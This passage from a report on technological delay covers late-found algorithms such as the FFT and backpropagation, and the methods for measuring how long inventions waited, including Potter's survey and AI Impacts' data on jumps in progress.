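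The same paper contains a second method, elastic hashing, that does not follow the greedy rule. To store an item, the program tries many slots in a nearly full area, then moves to an emptier area if it finds none free. The search order interleaves the areas, so the slot it finally uses comes up early when the program looks for the item again. An item can therefore take many probes to store but few to find. The average number of probes needed to find an item stays below a fixed number however full the table gets. This does not contradict Yao's theorem, which covers only greedy methods.

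However, funnel hashing may bring no gain when one slot in 1,024 is free. With base-two logarithms, the construction in the proof has 50 areas and blocks of 20 slots, so the last item could take up to 1,000 probes, against about 1,024 for the old method. With one slot in about a million free, the figures are 3,600 and about a million. A tuned version would probably do better, but the large gains come only in tables that are almost completely full.

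Programmers have easier ways to keep the number of probes low. If they leave a quarter of the slots free, the last item needs only about four probes. They can also let the program move items after storing them, which was already known to keep the average number of probes low even in a full table. The new bounds hold only if the program adds items without deleting any. Farach-Colton and colleagues point out that an earlier theorem rules out such results when the program adds and deletes items indefinitely.

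Theorists had looked for an answer. Several papers had discussed Yao's conjecture, and the authors describe the problem as "somewhat notoriously" open. But probably only dozens of people had searched, and the title of Yao's paper, *Uniform Hashing is Optimal*, is likely to have discouraged them.

Part of the method was already in print, though nobody had connected it with the conjecture. After releasing a first version, the authors learned that several earlier tables had used the same basic layout for other purposes. A small change to one of them, filter hashing, would also have disproved the conjecture.

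Farach-Colton and colleagues also proved that no table of this kind can beat their bounds without moving items. Unlike a conjecture, which only discourages people from looking for a better table of this kind, the proof rules one out. Theorists have continued to work on related tables, and *Incremental Open Addressing Has No Time-Space Tradeoff* (2026) cites a sequel by the same three authors.

### The fast Fourier transform

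A sound recording is a list of samples, numbers that give the air pressure at successive moments. A Fourier transform turns the list into the strengths of the frequencies in the sound. The direct way to find the strength of one frequency is to multiply each sample by the height of a wave of that frequency at the same moment, then add up the results. Doing this for N frequencies with N samples takes N² multiplications, or 1,048,576 when N is 1,024.

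The fast Fourier transform (FFT) avoids repeating work when it calculates the strengths of the waves that make up a signal. For the samples 5, 3, 1 and 7, one strength is their sum, 16. Another, for the wave that flips between up and down at every sample, is 5 − 3 + 1 − 7 = −4. The FFT gets both from the partial sums 5 + 1 = 6 and 3 + 7 = 10, since 6 + 10 = 16 and 6 − 10 = −4.

In the general case, the program splits the samples into those in even positions and those in odd positions, transforms each half, and combines the results. When combining, it uses each product for two frequencies, adding it for one and subtracting it for the other, so combining two halves of 512 samples takes 512 multiplications. The program splits the halves in the same way until single samples are left, which makes ten rounds of 512 multiplications, or 5,120 in all. The direct method needs about 205 times as many.

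James Cooley, a mathematician at IBM, learned of the idea behind the fast Fourier transform in late 1963 from the physicist Richard Garwin. At a meeting of President Kennedy's Scientific Advisory Committee, the statistician John Tukey had shown Garwin how to split a Fourier transform of N = a × b samples so that it takes about N(a + b) operations. For N = 1,024 = 32 × 32, that is 65,536 operations, and repeated splitting reduces the number further. Garwin told Cooley that he wanted to study a crystal of helium, but Cooley later found out that Garwin was more interested in detecting Soviet nuclear tests from seismic records. Cooley did not see the method's significance and gave the job of programming it slightly lower priority than his own research. Garwin's telephone calls, some of them to Cooley's manager, got it done. Cooley and Tukey published the method in April 1965.

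The method turned out to have a long history:

- Tukey himself pointed Cooley to a similar method that I. J. Good had published in 1958. Good's version splits N only into factors with no common divisor, so it cannot split 1,024 at all.
- L. H. Thomas, who had supervised Cooley's doctoral thesis, had used a method like Good's on punched-card machines in 1948. He said he had gone to the library and looked up a method, and then generalised what he found.
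- G. C. Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos had published the repeated halving in 1942. Philip Rudnick, an oceanographic researcher, had already programmed it from their article when the 1965 paper appeared.
- A 1924 textbook by Carl Runge and Hermann König contained the same step without giving it much prominence.
- The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out the essentials, probably around 1805, in a Latin manuscript that went into print in 1866, after his death.

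After the 1942 article appeared, others still found the idea independently. Lloyd Welch derived an FFT at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California at almost the same time as Cooley and Tukey. Roger Hockney used a form of it to solve physics equations before he had seen any of the papers.

Cooley thinks early users missed the importance of the method because it saves little on small problems. Danielson and Lanczos reported that a calculation by hand took 10 minutes for 8 coefficients (the strengths), 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64, so each doubling multiplied the time by 2.3 to 2.5. If the time had grown with the square of the size, 64 coefficients would have taken 640 minutes. The method was therefore already about 4.6 times faster at that size, a moderate improvement by the standard this report uses for neural networks.

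Computing 1,024 coefficients by hand with the fast method might have taken about 65 hours, and hardly anybody would have tried. Lanczos wrote that "if desired, this reduction process can be applied twice or three times". A computer program could apply it ten or more times with no extra work for the user. By 1965 engineers had also built converters that could sample a changing voltage several hundred thousand times a second, which provided a new source of long lists of numbers.

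For most of the 160 years from Gauss to Cooley and Tukey, the method therefore had little to offer. The delay after 1953 is harder to excuse. That year, Cooley and Tukey worked together on a way of analysing signals that gave good results without large Fourier transforms, because these took so much computation. An article published 11 years earlier already contained a faster way to compute them. Cooley blames the journal, which was respected in general science but had few readers among specialists in numerical calculation.

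The FFT had been found and then lost, and the wait for it was about 12 years. Among these algorithms, it is the clearest example of a simple method that offered a large gain but that the people who needed it did not have.

### Derivatives in reverse

To train a neural network, a program needs the gradient, a list of how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The obvious way to compute it is to run the network once, then run it again for each parameter with only that parameter changed slightly. For a network with a million parameters, this takes 1,000,001 runs.

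Reverse-mode differentiation finds the effect of every input on the result with one forward run and one backward pass. For y = (a + b) × b, with a = 2 and b = 3, the program first stores u = a + b = 5 and y = u × b = 15. It then works backwards from y. Raising u by a small amount raises y by b times that amount, so the effect of u is 3. The input a affects y only through u, which rises by the same amount as a, so its effect is also 3. The input b affects y both through u (3) and directly (5), so its effect is 8. In a longer calculation, the program repeats this for each value. It multiplies the effect of every later value that uses it directly by the local rate of change, and adds up the results.

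Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that for calculations built from additions and multiplications, the reverse mode computes the gradient with at most about three times as many multiplications as the function itself, however many inputs there are. With a million parameters, the obvious method, which evaluates the function again for each parameter, takes more than 300,000 times as many multiplications as the reverse mode. The reverse mode needs more memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass. Griewank notes that this was a serious concern when computers had little memory. Programs can use less by storing only some of the values and recalculating the rest.

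People in many fields found the method independently. Chemical engineers were using it by about 1965, and designers of electronic circuits had a version of it in the same decade. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa thought of it in a Copenhagen park in 1970, as a way to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. Bernt Speelpenning reached it in 1980 while working on software that writes programs, and Paul Werbos discussed it for neural networks in 1982. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987 after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be calculated with about as much computation as the function itself.

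When Griewank found his own version of the method in 1987, it was already famous as backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) explains that the two are essentially the same. Backpropagation became popular mainly through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

Linnainmaa's work shows that an idea can be in print and still not reach the people who need it. He published part of it in English in 1976, but as a paper on rounding errors, not as a fast way to compute gradients. According to Griewank, there was little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. In 1982 Philip Wolfe, a specialist in optimisation, complained of a "common misconception" that computing a gradient takes about n + 1 times as much work as computing the function, where n is the number of inputs. People who believed that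 had no reason to look for a faster method in a paper on rounding errors.

Counting from 1953, the first discovery of backpropagation took about 12 years, much the same as the FFT. Neural network researchers did not have it until 1986, about 20 years after the chemical engineers. That delay is at the edge of what counts as late here, and poor computers probably do not fully explain it, since circuit designers were using a version of the method in the 1960s. This case is the closest to the question about neural networks, although backpropagation is a way of training a network and not an architecture.

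Dynamic programming for comparing sequences has a similar reputation. Suppose we want the smallest number of single-letter changes (inserting, deleting or replacing a letter) that turns one word into another. Two ten-letter words can be lined up in 8,097,453 ways, so checking them all is impractical for much longer words. Dynamic programming instead fills in a table with ten rows and ten columns. Each cell holds the smallest number of changes that turns the beginning of one word into the beginning of the other. The program can work out each cell from three neighbouring cells, so the whole table takes 100 short steps.

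By the usual account, people working on speech recognition, proteins and text each came up with such a table around 1970. If so, the idea was easy to find once somebody had long sequences to compare and a computer to compare them on, and the delay was short.

### Which ideas people were searching for and had not found

Only Karatsuba's multiplication and the hash table result were missing in the strict sense that nobody had them, and each falls short on one question in the coding sheet for devices. Karatsuba's method was simple, but hardly anyone had searched for it. People had searched for a better hash table for 40 years, so the hash table result is the only one of these algorithms that was clearly late. It also has the least practical value of them, so few people outside theoretical computer science had a reason to want it.

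This is roughly what the claim about crowded fields predicts. Researchers found the valuable methods within about 12 years of computers making them worthwhile, and the one that took 40 years mattered mainly to specialists. But these are all famous cases, so they cannot show how often the claim holds.

The answer also changes if we count an algorithm as missing whenever its users didn't have it, even if someone had already found it. A forgotten paper can reduce a laboratory's computation as suddenly as a new idea can. By that standard, the FFT was missing from 1953 to 1965, although it was simple and people wanted it and searched for it. It offered a gain of about 200 times on a list of 1,024 numbers. Backpropagation was in the same position among neural network researchers until 1986.

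Looking through old papers is an easy way to search for lost ideas. Cooley recommended it because people who had to calculate by hand had good reason to invent clever methods, and some of the ideas they discarded might be useful on a computer.

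## Choosing cases without favouring the memorable ones

The devices and algorithms above became examples because their delays surprised somebody. Hardly anyone writes an essay about an invention that appeared on time, so late cases are far more common in essays on the subject than in history. To learn how often simple ideas come late, we need a set of inventions compiled without regard to delay, and we need to date the prompt ones as carefully as the late ones.

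### What a list of examples can show

Suppose a historian knows of ten simple inventions that were found more than 100 years after they became possible. Those ten are 5 per cent of all simple inventions if there are 200, but only 0.05 per cent if there are 20,000. She doesn't know how many there are, so she can't calculate even a minimum rate of late invention. The true rate may be higher than that minimum, because she hasn't dated the other inventions.

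Even the floor can drop, because striking delays attract audits, which often shorten them, as with the bicycle. If audits shorten six of her ten delays so much that they no longer qualify, the floor in a class of 200 falls from 5 to 2 per cent.

People make the opposite mistake when they calculate a rate from a hand-picked list. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often a technology improves in a sudden jump. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group gathered about 90 suggestions from Facebook, Quora, a bounty on its website and an image search for abrupt graphs, then kept the cases for which it could find data. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that 12 of 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. The group treats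 this figure as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because it had gone looking for them.

### Drawing the sample

In a better procedure, the researcher first writes a rule for what belongs in the class, before looking at any case. Otherwise she could classify the wheeled suitcase as a simple invention or a niche product depending on whether she wants a high or a low rate. One possible rule would admit any device or method that came into use between 1750 and 1950 and counts as simple on the coding sheet for devices, regardless of its delay or fame.

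She also has to decide how broad each entry should be. "Robotics" covers hundreds of inventions and "condoms" only a few, so a class of broad entries will usually contain more surprises per entry.

Next the researcher needs a catalogue that somebody compiled for another purpose. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about sudden jumps. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24 per cent) had a big jump, and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which makes 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. The rate in the hand-picked set was four times as high.

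Sempere also compared broad technologies with narrow ones. Big jumps were equally common in both groups, at 24 per cent. Medium jumps were more common among broad technologies, at 29 per cent against 10 per cent for narrow ones.

Every catalogue is selective. Criscuolo et al., who study how firms decide what to patent, point out that selection affects any dataset that has already been filtered, such as published papers, which exclude rejected and abandoned ones. Wikipedia's editors list technologies that became important. Inventions without a market tend to drop out of history, and Roots of Progress mentions a Korean printing press with movable type that predated Gutenberg's. If a catalogue omits an early version like that, the invention seems to have taken longer to arrive than it did.

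Leaving out unimportant inventions does little harm, because the question concerns large gains. But a late invention should have the same chance of being included as a prompt one of equal importance. Merging several catalogues reduces the influence of any one compiler's taste. Economists who debate whether major innovations come in waves have drawn up several lists, and *Breaking the waves* combines earlier ones into a new series. Its tests support only the weakest claim about clustering, that the number of innovations varies more from year to year than it would if they arrived at random at a steady rate. Even so, a sample from one short period could be untypical, so the researcher should draw at random from the whole span of the catalogue.

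She then codes every entry, including inventions that seem to have arrived promptly. Sempere published a sheet of this kind in *Added techprior database* (2020), with one row per technology and columns for dates, comments, and the presence and size of a jump. Most rows in such a sheet will be unremarkable. For instance, Marginal Revolution puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. If she leaves out rows like this one, she can't calculate what share of inventions came late.

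Two people should code the sample independently. Sempere worked alone and warned that his interest in sudden jumps might lead him to see too many. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his 50 technologies, which provides a partial check on his judgement. He had marked seven of the eight as big jumps, and AI Impacts confirmed three. If the same share of all 12 big jumps he marked held up, about five would be left. But AI Impacts can confirm a jump only where good data exist, and Sempere complained that its test excluded the fall in book prices after the printing press.

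Hiding the date of an invention from the coders is harder, since most people know roughly when the bicycle appeared. One solution is for one coder to list what the device needed, such as wire-spoked wheels and rubber tyres, and for another, who does not know what the device is, to date each item. The latest of those dates is the feasible date.

The researcher should then report how far the coders agree on the late cases, because overall agreement can mislead. Suppose each coder marks ten of 200 inventions as late, and six are on both lists. The coders agree on 192 inventions, or 96 per cent, but on only six of the 14 that either of them marked as late. The rate of late inventions lies between 3 per cent, counting only the six, and 7 per cent, counting all 14.

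If the researcher audits only her late cases, the audits can lower the rate of late cases but never raise it. So for each late case she should audit the next entry in the catalogue just as thoroughly. This keeps her from choosing which entry to audit, and in a chronological catalogue the next entry comes from about the same period.

Suppose the audit confirms four of the ten late cases and finds that one of the ten neighbours was also late. Counting only the four confirmed cases gives a rate of 4 in 200, or 2 per cent. But if one in ten of the 190 supposedly prompt inventions was late, there are 19 more late cases, and the rate is 11.5 per cent. One neighbour in ten is weak evidence, but it would be a good reason to audit more of the supposedly prompt inventions.

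Finally, she should calculate the result under several reasonable rules. Sempere found that the big jumps came on average 1,055 years after the first mention of the technology. When he dropped printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, the average fell to 88 years. The implied chance of a jump in any one year rose from about 0.1 to about 1 per cent, although the technologies were nearly the same. Chance adds further uncertainty, because even if the coders make no mistakes, finding ten late cases among 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 9 per cent.

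### How growth hides long waits

Even a fair sample from a good catalogue can make waits look too short. Epidemic researchers face the same problem when they measure how long one infection takes to lead to the next. They usually start with a new patient and ask when the person who infected that patient caught the disease. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, explain why this method gives times that are too short while an epidemic is growing. Far more people caught the disease last week than a month ago, so a new patient probably caught it from somebody infected recently.

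The same is true of ideas in a growing field. Suppose that the number of ideas becoming feasible each year grows continuously at 10 per cent a year, and that people find half of them at once and the other half after exactly 20 years. If 1,000 ideas became feasible in 2020, only about 135 did in 2000. The discoveries of 2020 then consist of 500 new ideas and about 68 old ones. Someone who used that year's discoveries to estimate the share of ideas that wait 20 years would get 12 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

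In general, let f(w) be the true share of ideas that wait w years, and let g be the yearly growth rate of newly feasible ideas. Ideas found this year after a wait of w years became feasible w years ago, when there were fewer of them by a factor of e^(−gw). So a sample taken by date of discovery shows waits in proportion to

f(w) × e^(−gw).

With growth g at 10 per cent a year and a wait w of 20 years, the factor is e^(−2), or about 0.14, so the sample under-counts 20-year waits about sevenfold relative to immediate finds. At 2 per cent growth, it under-counts 100-year waits by the same factor.

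The sample also understates the average wait. If each idea has a yearly discovery rate of 5 per cent, the average wait is 20 years. At 10 per cent growth, the waits in the sample look as if the rate were 5 + 10 = 15 per cent, so their average is less than 7 years.

A related error can be large in real data. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) estimated the time between catching COVID-19 and showing symptoms from 65 early cases, before people who would fall ill later had entered the data. Correcting for this raised the average from 3.49 days to 4.69, and the estimated chance that symptoms would take longer than 14 days from 0.06 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The error was far greater for the long delays that mattered for quarantine than for the average.

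A researcher can correct for growth by giving longer waits more weight, so that at 10 per cent growth a year, a 20-year wait counts as about seven cases. But nobody directly observes how fast the number of newly feasible ideas grows, so she has to guess the rate, perhaps from the number of papers or researchers. If the rate was 5 per cent, a 20-year wait should count as fewer than three cases. Weighting also can't correct for waits so long that the sample contains no examples of them.

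*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends working forwards instead. For inventions, this means taking all the ideas that became feasible in, say, the 1850s and recording when people found each one. Growth then causes no distortion, because every idea in the group became feasible at about the same time.

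The group is missing the ideas that nobody has found yet. This is truncation, which Charniga and colleagues distinguish from censoring in data on the delay between infection and symptoms. A delay is censored when doctors know that a person was infected but the study ends before symptoms appear, so they can record only a minimum length for the delay. A case is truncated when it never enters the data, because doctors only learn of people who have symptoms.

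A sample of inventions can't include ideas nobody has found yet. This may not matter much for ideas from the 1850s, because people have had about 170 years to find them. But an idea that became feasible in 2016 can have waited ten years at most, so a sample of recent ideas contains no long waits, however common they will turn out to be. Open problems are a partial exception, because mathematicians write down a question before anyone can answer it. For 40 years, Yao's conjecture about hash tables would have counted as a censored case, meaning one whose wait had not yet ended. Most missing ideas can't be counted this way because nobody has written down the question.

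Growth also complicates the finding that waits have become shorter. Marcellus' *How long do we wait for new inventions*, a page by an investment firm, quotes Brian Potter's results. Potter had the AI model Claude estimate how early each of 190 major inventions could have appeared, and Claude gave dates for 166. Claude's estimates imply waits of more than 100 years for 29 of the roughly 106 inventions that appeared before 1900 (27 per cent), compared with one of the 60 that appeared later (2 per cent).

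Steady growth could not produce this pattern, because it hides the same share of long waits in every period, but accelerating growth could. The odds of a long wait fell about twentyfold. For waits of about 150 years, a rise in growth from 1 to 3 per cent a year, kept up throughout, would reduce the odds by a factor of e³, which is also about 20. Waits may really have shortened, since there are far more inventors now, but we can't tell from Potter's dates alone by how much.

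A similar dispute concerns patents. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents were becoming less disruptive over time. A reply, *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023), attributes the result for patents to measurement bias, including truncation, and finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980. Both could be right, because the number of highly disruptive patents can rise while their share falls if the total grows faster.

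### One case, many classes

Even with a perfect sample, we would still have to choose which rate of late discovery to apply. A missing improvement to neural network architecture would be a simple invention, an algorithm, and an idea overlooked by a crowded field, and each of these classes has its own rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

People usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for the view that a probability is a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster cannot escape the problem by calling the estimate a personal judgement.

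The traditional advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. These requirements conflict because a narrower class has fewer cases. Suppose 50 of the 200 inventions came from crowded fields, and one of those 50 was late, compared with nine of the other 150. The narrow class looks more relevant, and its rate is 2 per cent. But if an audit removed that late case, the rate would fall to zero, and if it added another, the rate would double.

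A University of Kent blog post discusses the legal scholar Edward Cheng's 2009 proposal that courts choose between classes with a statistical test, Akaike's Information Criterion. The test scores how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each number the analyst had to estimate, so a lower score is better. In the example, a single rate of 5 per cent for all 200 inventions scores 81.4, slightly better than the 81.9 for separate rates of 2 and 6 per cent. With ten times as many inventions and the same percentages, separate rates would score clearly better, at 782.9 against 796.1.

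This gives different analysts a consistent way to choose and discourages them from splitting the data too finely. But it can compare only the classes that somebody has proposed, and with 200 cases its result mostly reflects how little data there is. It does not show that crowded fields and other fields miss ideas equally often.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, and that statistical tools can then minimise it efficiently, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. Whether architecture research is missing a large improvement is an individual case.

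Project planners deal with the same difficulty. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that people planning a project focus on its details and expect it to go better than similar projects have. They advised planners to start from the record of those projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the costs of large public works, developed this into a method called reference class forecasting.

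Suppose a city expects a new tram line to cost £100 million. Its planners can set a budget without predicting what will go wrong, by looking up how far 40 completed tram lines went over budget. Twenty overran by no more than 30 per cent, and 32 by no more than 60 per cent. The city would therefore have an even chance of staying within a budget of £130 million, and a four in five chance with £160 million.

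They still have to choose a class of projects. The second figure might be £170 million if they used all rail projects, or £145 million if they used only the city's own past projects. No rule determines which class to use, so it is sensible to calculate all three figures and report the range.

This method suits tram lines better than inventions. Governments keep accounts, for other purposes, of projects that went badly as well as those that went well. Only cancelled projects lack a final cost, and people at least know that those existed. The planners are also estimating a typical overrun, which varies only moderately between classes, whereas the rate of a rare event can vary much more. In the example above, the rate is 2 per cent for crowded fields, 5 per cent for all inventions and 6 per cent for uncrowded fields. A forecaster should report this threefold range along with the rule behind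 each figure.

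## How long inventions waited and how big a jump they made

Two research projects have gathered enough cases to give rough frequencies. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, surveyed how long major inventions waited. AI Impacts measured how far 38 technological trends jumped ahead of their earlier progress. Neither project measured both waits and gains, so neither directly gives the share of ideas that came late and brought a large gain.

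### Potter's survey

Potter's question came from the history of the maser, a microwave amplifier that preceded the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades when the physicist Charles Townes put them together. Potter wanted to know whether such waits are common. The blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces much of his article, *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*

His list of about 190 inventions comes from *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, his earlier study of how often several people invent the same thing. He took the inventions from between 1800 and 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which admits only "nonincremental" inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history. Like Sempere's sample, the list relies on editors who were presumably not thinking about delays.

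Potter then had Claude estimate two dates for each invention. Roughly, the "earliest plausible" date is when someone could conceivably have made it, and the "earliest straightforward" date is when it would have been an easy step from existing technology. According to Marginal Revolution, he has published the full prompt and all the answers.

Of the 166 inventions that Claude dated, 107 (64 per cent) appeared within 50 years of the plausible date, and 150 (90 per cent) within 50 years of the straightforward date. More than half appeared within 10 years of the straightforward date. Thirty (18 per cent) came more than 100 years after the plausible date, and eight of those came more than 1,000 years after it.

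The choice of date makes a big difference. Fifty-nine inventions waited more than 50 years by the plausible date, but only 16 did by the straightforward date. The 24 inventions without dates make less difference. If all of them had waited more than 100 years, the share of inventions that waited that long would rise from 18 to 28 per cent, and if none had, it would fall to 16 per cent.

Waits were much shorter in the twentieth century. All 60 inventions after 1900 appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date, and three quarters of them within 10. Before 1900, 16 inventions took longer than 50 years, about 15 per cent of the total for that period. If that rate had continued, the chance of seeing no such waits among the next 60 inventions would have been less than 1 in 10,000, so luck can't explain the change. However, a growing field also makes long waits look rarer than they are.

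### The inventions that waited longest

Potter sorted the inventions by the kind of problem they solved, such as mechanical, chemical or medical. Medical inventions waited longest and electronic ones the shortest time. One reason is that some medical devices had no use yet. A hypodermic needle, for example, is little use without a drug worth injecting, such as morphine, which chemists first isolated in 1804. Another reason is that experiments on patients are dangerous. Potter reports that the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose of his anaesthetic.

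Medicine is a poor guide to architecture research because experiments on neural networks harm nobody when they fail, and small ones are cheap. Electronics is probably a better guide, and Potter counted software as electronics in his earlier study.

Several of the longest waits ended with something that barely worked. John Loud's 1888 ballpoint pen, which Claude thought could have come much earlier, wrote badly and did not sell. László Bíró, who usually gets the credit for the first useful ballpoint, made his in 1938, and ballpoints are still hard to manufacture. Potter says much the same about the running machine, an early zip and an early sound recorder. Under Crawford's rule that an invention must solve the whole problem, neither Loud's pen nor any of these three devices would end a wait.

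Other inventions may have had to wait for customers. Elisha Otis's safety brake for lifts was of little use until steam engines or another power source made lifts common. Barbed wire may have had to wait until people wanted to fence very large areas of grazing land.

Potter thinks a few inventions might have been useful much earlier if anybody had thought of them. The three he names, about 2 per cent of the 166, are the safety pin, Blanchard's lathe for copying irregular shapes, and Neilson's hot blast, which feeds an iron furnace with heated air. He allows that there may have been good reasons for the delay even in these cases. The hot blast is the most interesting here, because iron makers competed with one another and had to pay for their fuel.

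### How far to trust the dates

The dates are best guesses by Claude, an AI model, and Potter "wouldn't swear" to their accuracy. Claude had read about these inventions, and histories of technology often explain why an invention appeared when it did. This could pull the estimates towards the actual invention dates and make the waits look too short.

In The Roots of Progress, Crawford says he would want evidence of three things before accepting that something could not have come earlier: people had a strong motive, they made several attempts, and a new technology then made a large, measurable difference. He thinks the computer passes this test. Earlier machines worked but were slow, the armed forces wanted speed, and the vacuum tube, an amplifier from 1907, made computing about a thousand times faster. Few of the 166 dates can have evidence this strong.

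Some errors probably go the other way. Marginal Revolution lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete among the inventions furthest behind their time, and ranks canning and the Jacquard loom (which wove patterns from punched cards) not far below them. But a closer look at the stethoscope and the running machine reduced their waits to about 16 and 121 years. Nobody has checked Claude's short waits as closely, so we don't know how many are too short.

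Another problem is that the list mixes simple inventions with complicated ones. A complicated device becomes feasible only when the last of its many parts is available. The jet engine, for instance, needed good compressors and heat-resistant steels. A simple device needs fewer things, so it can become feasible much earlier.

The overall share of long waits could therefore understate the share among simple inventions. Suppose that 40 of the 166 inventions were simple and that they accounted for 20 of the 30 waits over 100 years. Then 50 per cent of the simple inventions would have waited that long, compared with 8 per cent of the others. The 40 and the 20 are made up, since nobody has classified the inventions by simplicity, but the safety pin and the stethoscope suggest that simple inventions are overrepresented among the long waits.

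### What zero out of 60 allows

It is tempting to read "none of 60" as "never". If p is the true share of inventions with a wait of more than 50 years, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 60 is

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

If p is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no long waits is 55 per cent. If p is 5 per cent, the chance is 4.6 per cent. By convention, we reject any value of p that makes this result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value we can keep is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9 per cent. For zero cases out of n, this limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 5 per cent here.

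So up to about one in 20 important inventions could have waited more than 50 years, even in the twentieth century. If we use the plausible date and a threshold of 100 years instead, one of the 60 was late, and the same method gives an upper bound of about 8 per cent. Both bounds account only for sampling error. One model supplied all 60 dates, and the bounds don't account for any tendency it has to date inventions too late.

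A 50-year threshold is also too long for neural networks, since the transformer is only nine years old. Of the 60 inventions after 1900, 15 (a quarter) appeared more than 10 years after the straightforward date. Allowing for chance, the true share could be from about 15 to 38 per cent. Waits of more than 10 years were evidently common, though many of the 15 inventions may have been neither simple nor a large improvement.

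Like any sample of inventions, Potter's list also contains only ideas that somebody found. If 80 equally important ideas had become feasible in the early twentieth century, and people had found 60 of them promptly but still not found the other 20, the list would look exactly as it does now. The list also stops at 1970, so it would omit an idea that became feasible in 1930 and that somebody found in 1990. The bound of 5 per cent therefore applies only to the important inventions that people made between 1900 and 1970, and does not limit how many feasible ideas they failed to find.

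### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts looked for a numerical record of progress for each suggested case. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, the researchers used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day.

The researchers measured each jump by calculating how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same progress, then subtracting the time it actually took. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development has now brought it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years.

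When a measure grows by a fixed percentage each year, the number of years of progress that a jump in performance equals depends on the growth rate. A tenfold improvement equals about 116 years of progress if the measure grows by 2 per cent a year, but only 3.3 years if it doubles every year.

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and ignores anything under 10. If the computation needed for a given result already halved every year, a tenfold saving would be worth only about three years, so AI Impacts would ignore it. This may partly explain why its two AI trends look smooth. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and made the method famous, was only a few years ahead of the contest's earlier trend. In computer chess, the most striking result was a 2008 program that was four years ahead.

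A commenter on Sempere's article, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, objected to this way of measuring. The commenter argued that almost anything can look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables, and that it would be better to ask whether the change was sudden for other groups. Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed his cases in this way. But the objection applies to compute savings. If three years of normal progress arrived in one month, specialists who follow the trend might not be surprised, but governments would have three years less to prepare.

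The method also misses some late inventions. If the last record in the example were 100 years old instead of five, the rise from 600 to 800 would not count as a jump, because the old trend would have reached 800 by then. A simple idea that ended a century without progress would count only if it raised the record above the old trend.

AI Impacts found at least one jump of 10 years or more in 20 of its 38 trends, and a jump of 100 years or more in 15. Many of these came from patchy data, so a researcher judged whether each one was a clear break with an established trend. Only 12 trends, the 32 per cent mentioned earlier, had a large jump that was also a clear break.

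In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that large, clear jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points on average, but 14 per cent of total progress. She concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

### What caused the ten clearest jumps

Ten events produced all the large, clear jumps. Grace describes each one and suggests a cause for several. The last column of the table addresses whether the jump came from a simple idea that people could have used long before.

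| Event | Jump in years | Likely cause | Simple idea, long feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | A state with the means and the wish to build it | No, it took great resources |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | About 400 | One engineer's ambition | No, it was a much larger ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | A new method, after failed attempts | No |
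| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Money and persistence | No |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Demand for a weapon of terror | Perhaps feasible earlier, but hardly simple |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range | No |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | New physics and huge spending | No |
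| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | Rockets at last had the range | No |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 140 | An unexpected kind of material | Closest to yes |

The first nonstop transatlantic flight shows that a record can jump even when nobody has overlooked anything. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft got faster for another 16 years before one could cross nonstop, and that one was about four times as fast as the best liner.

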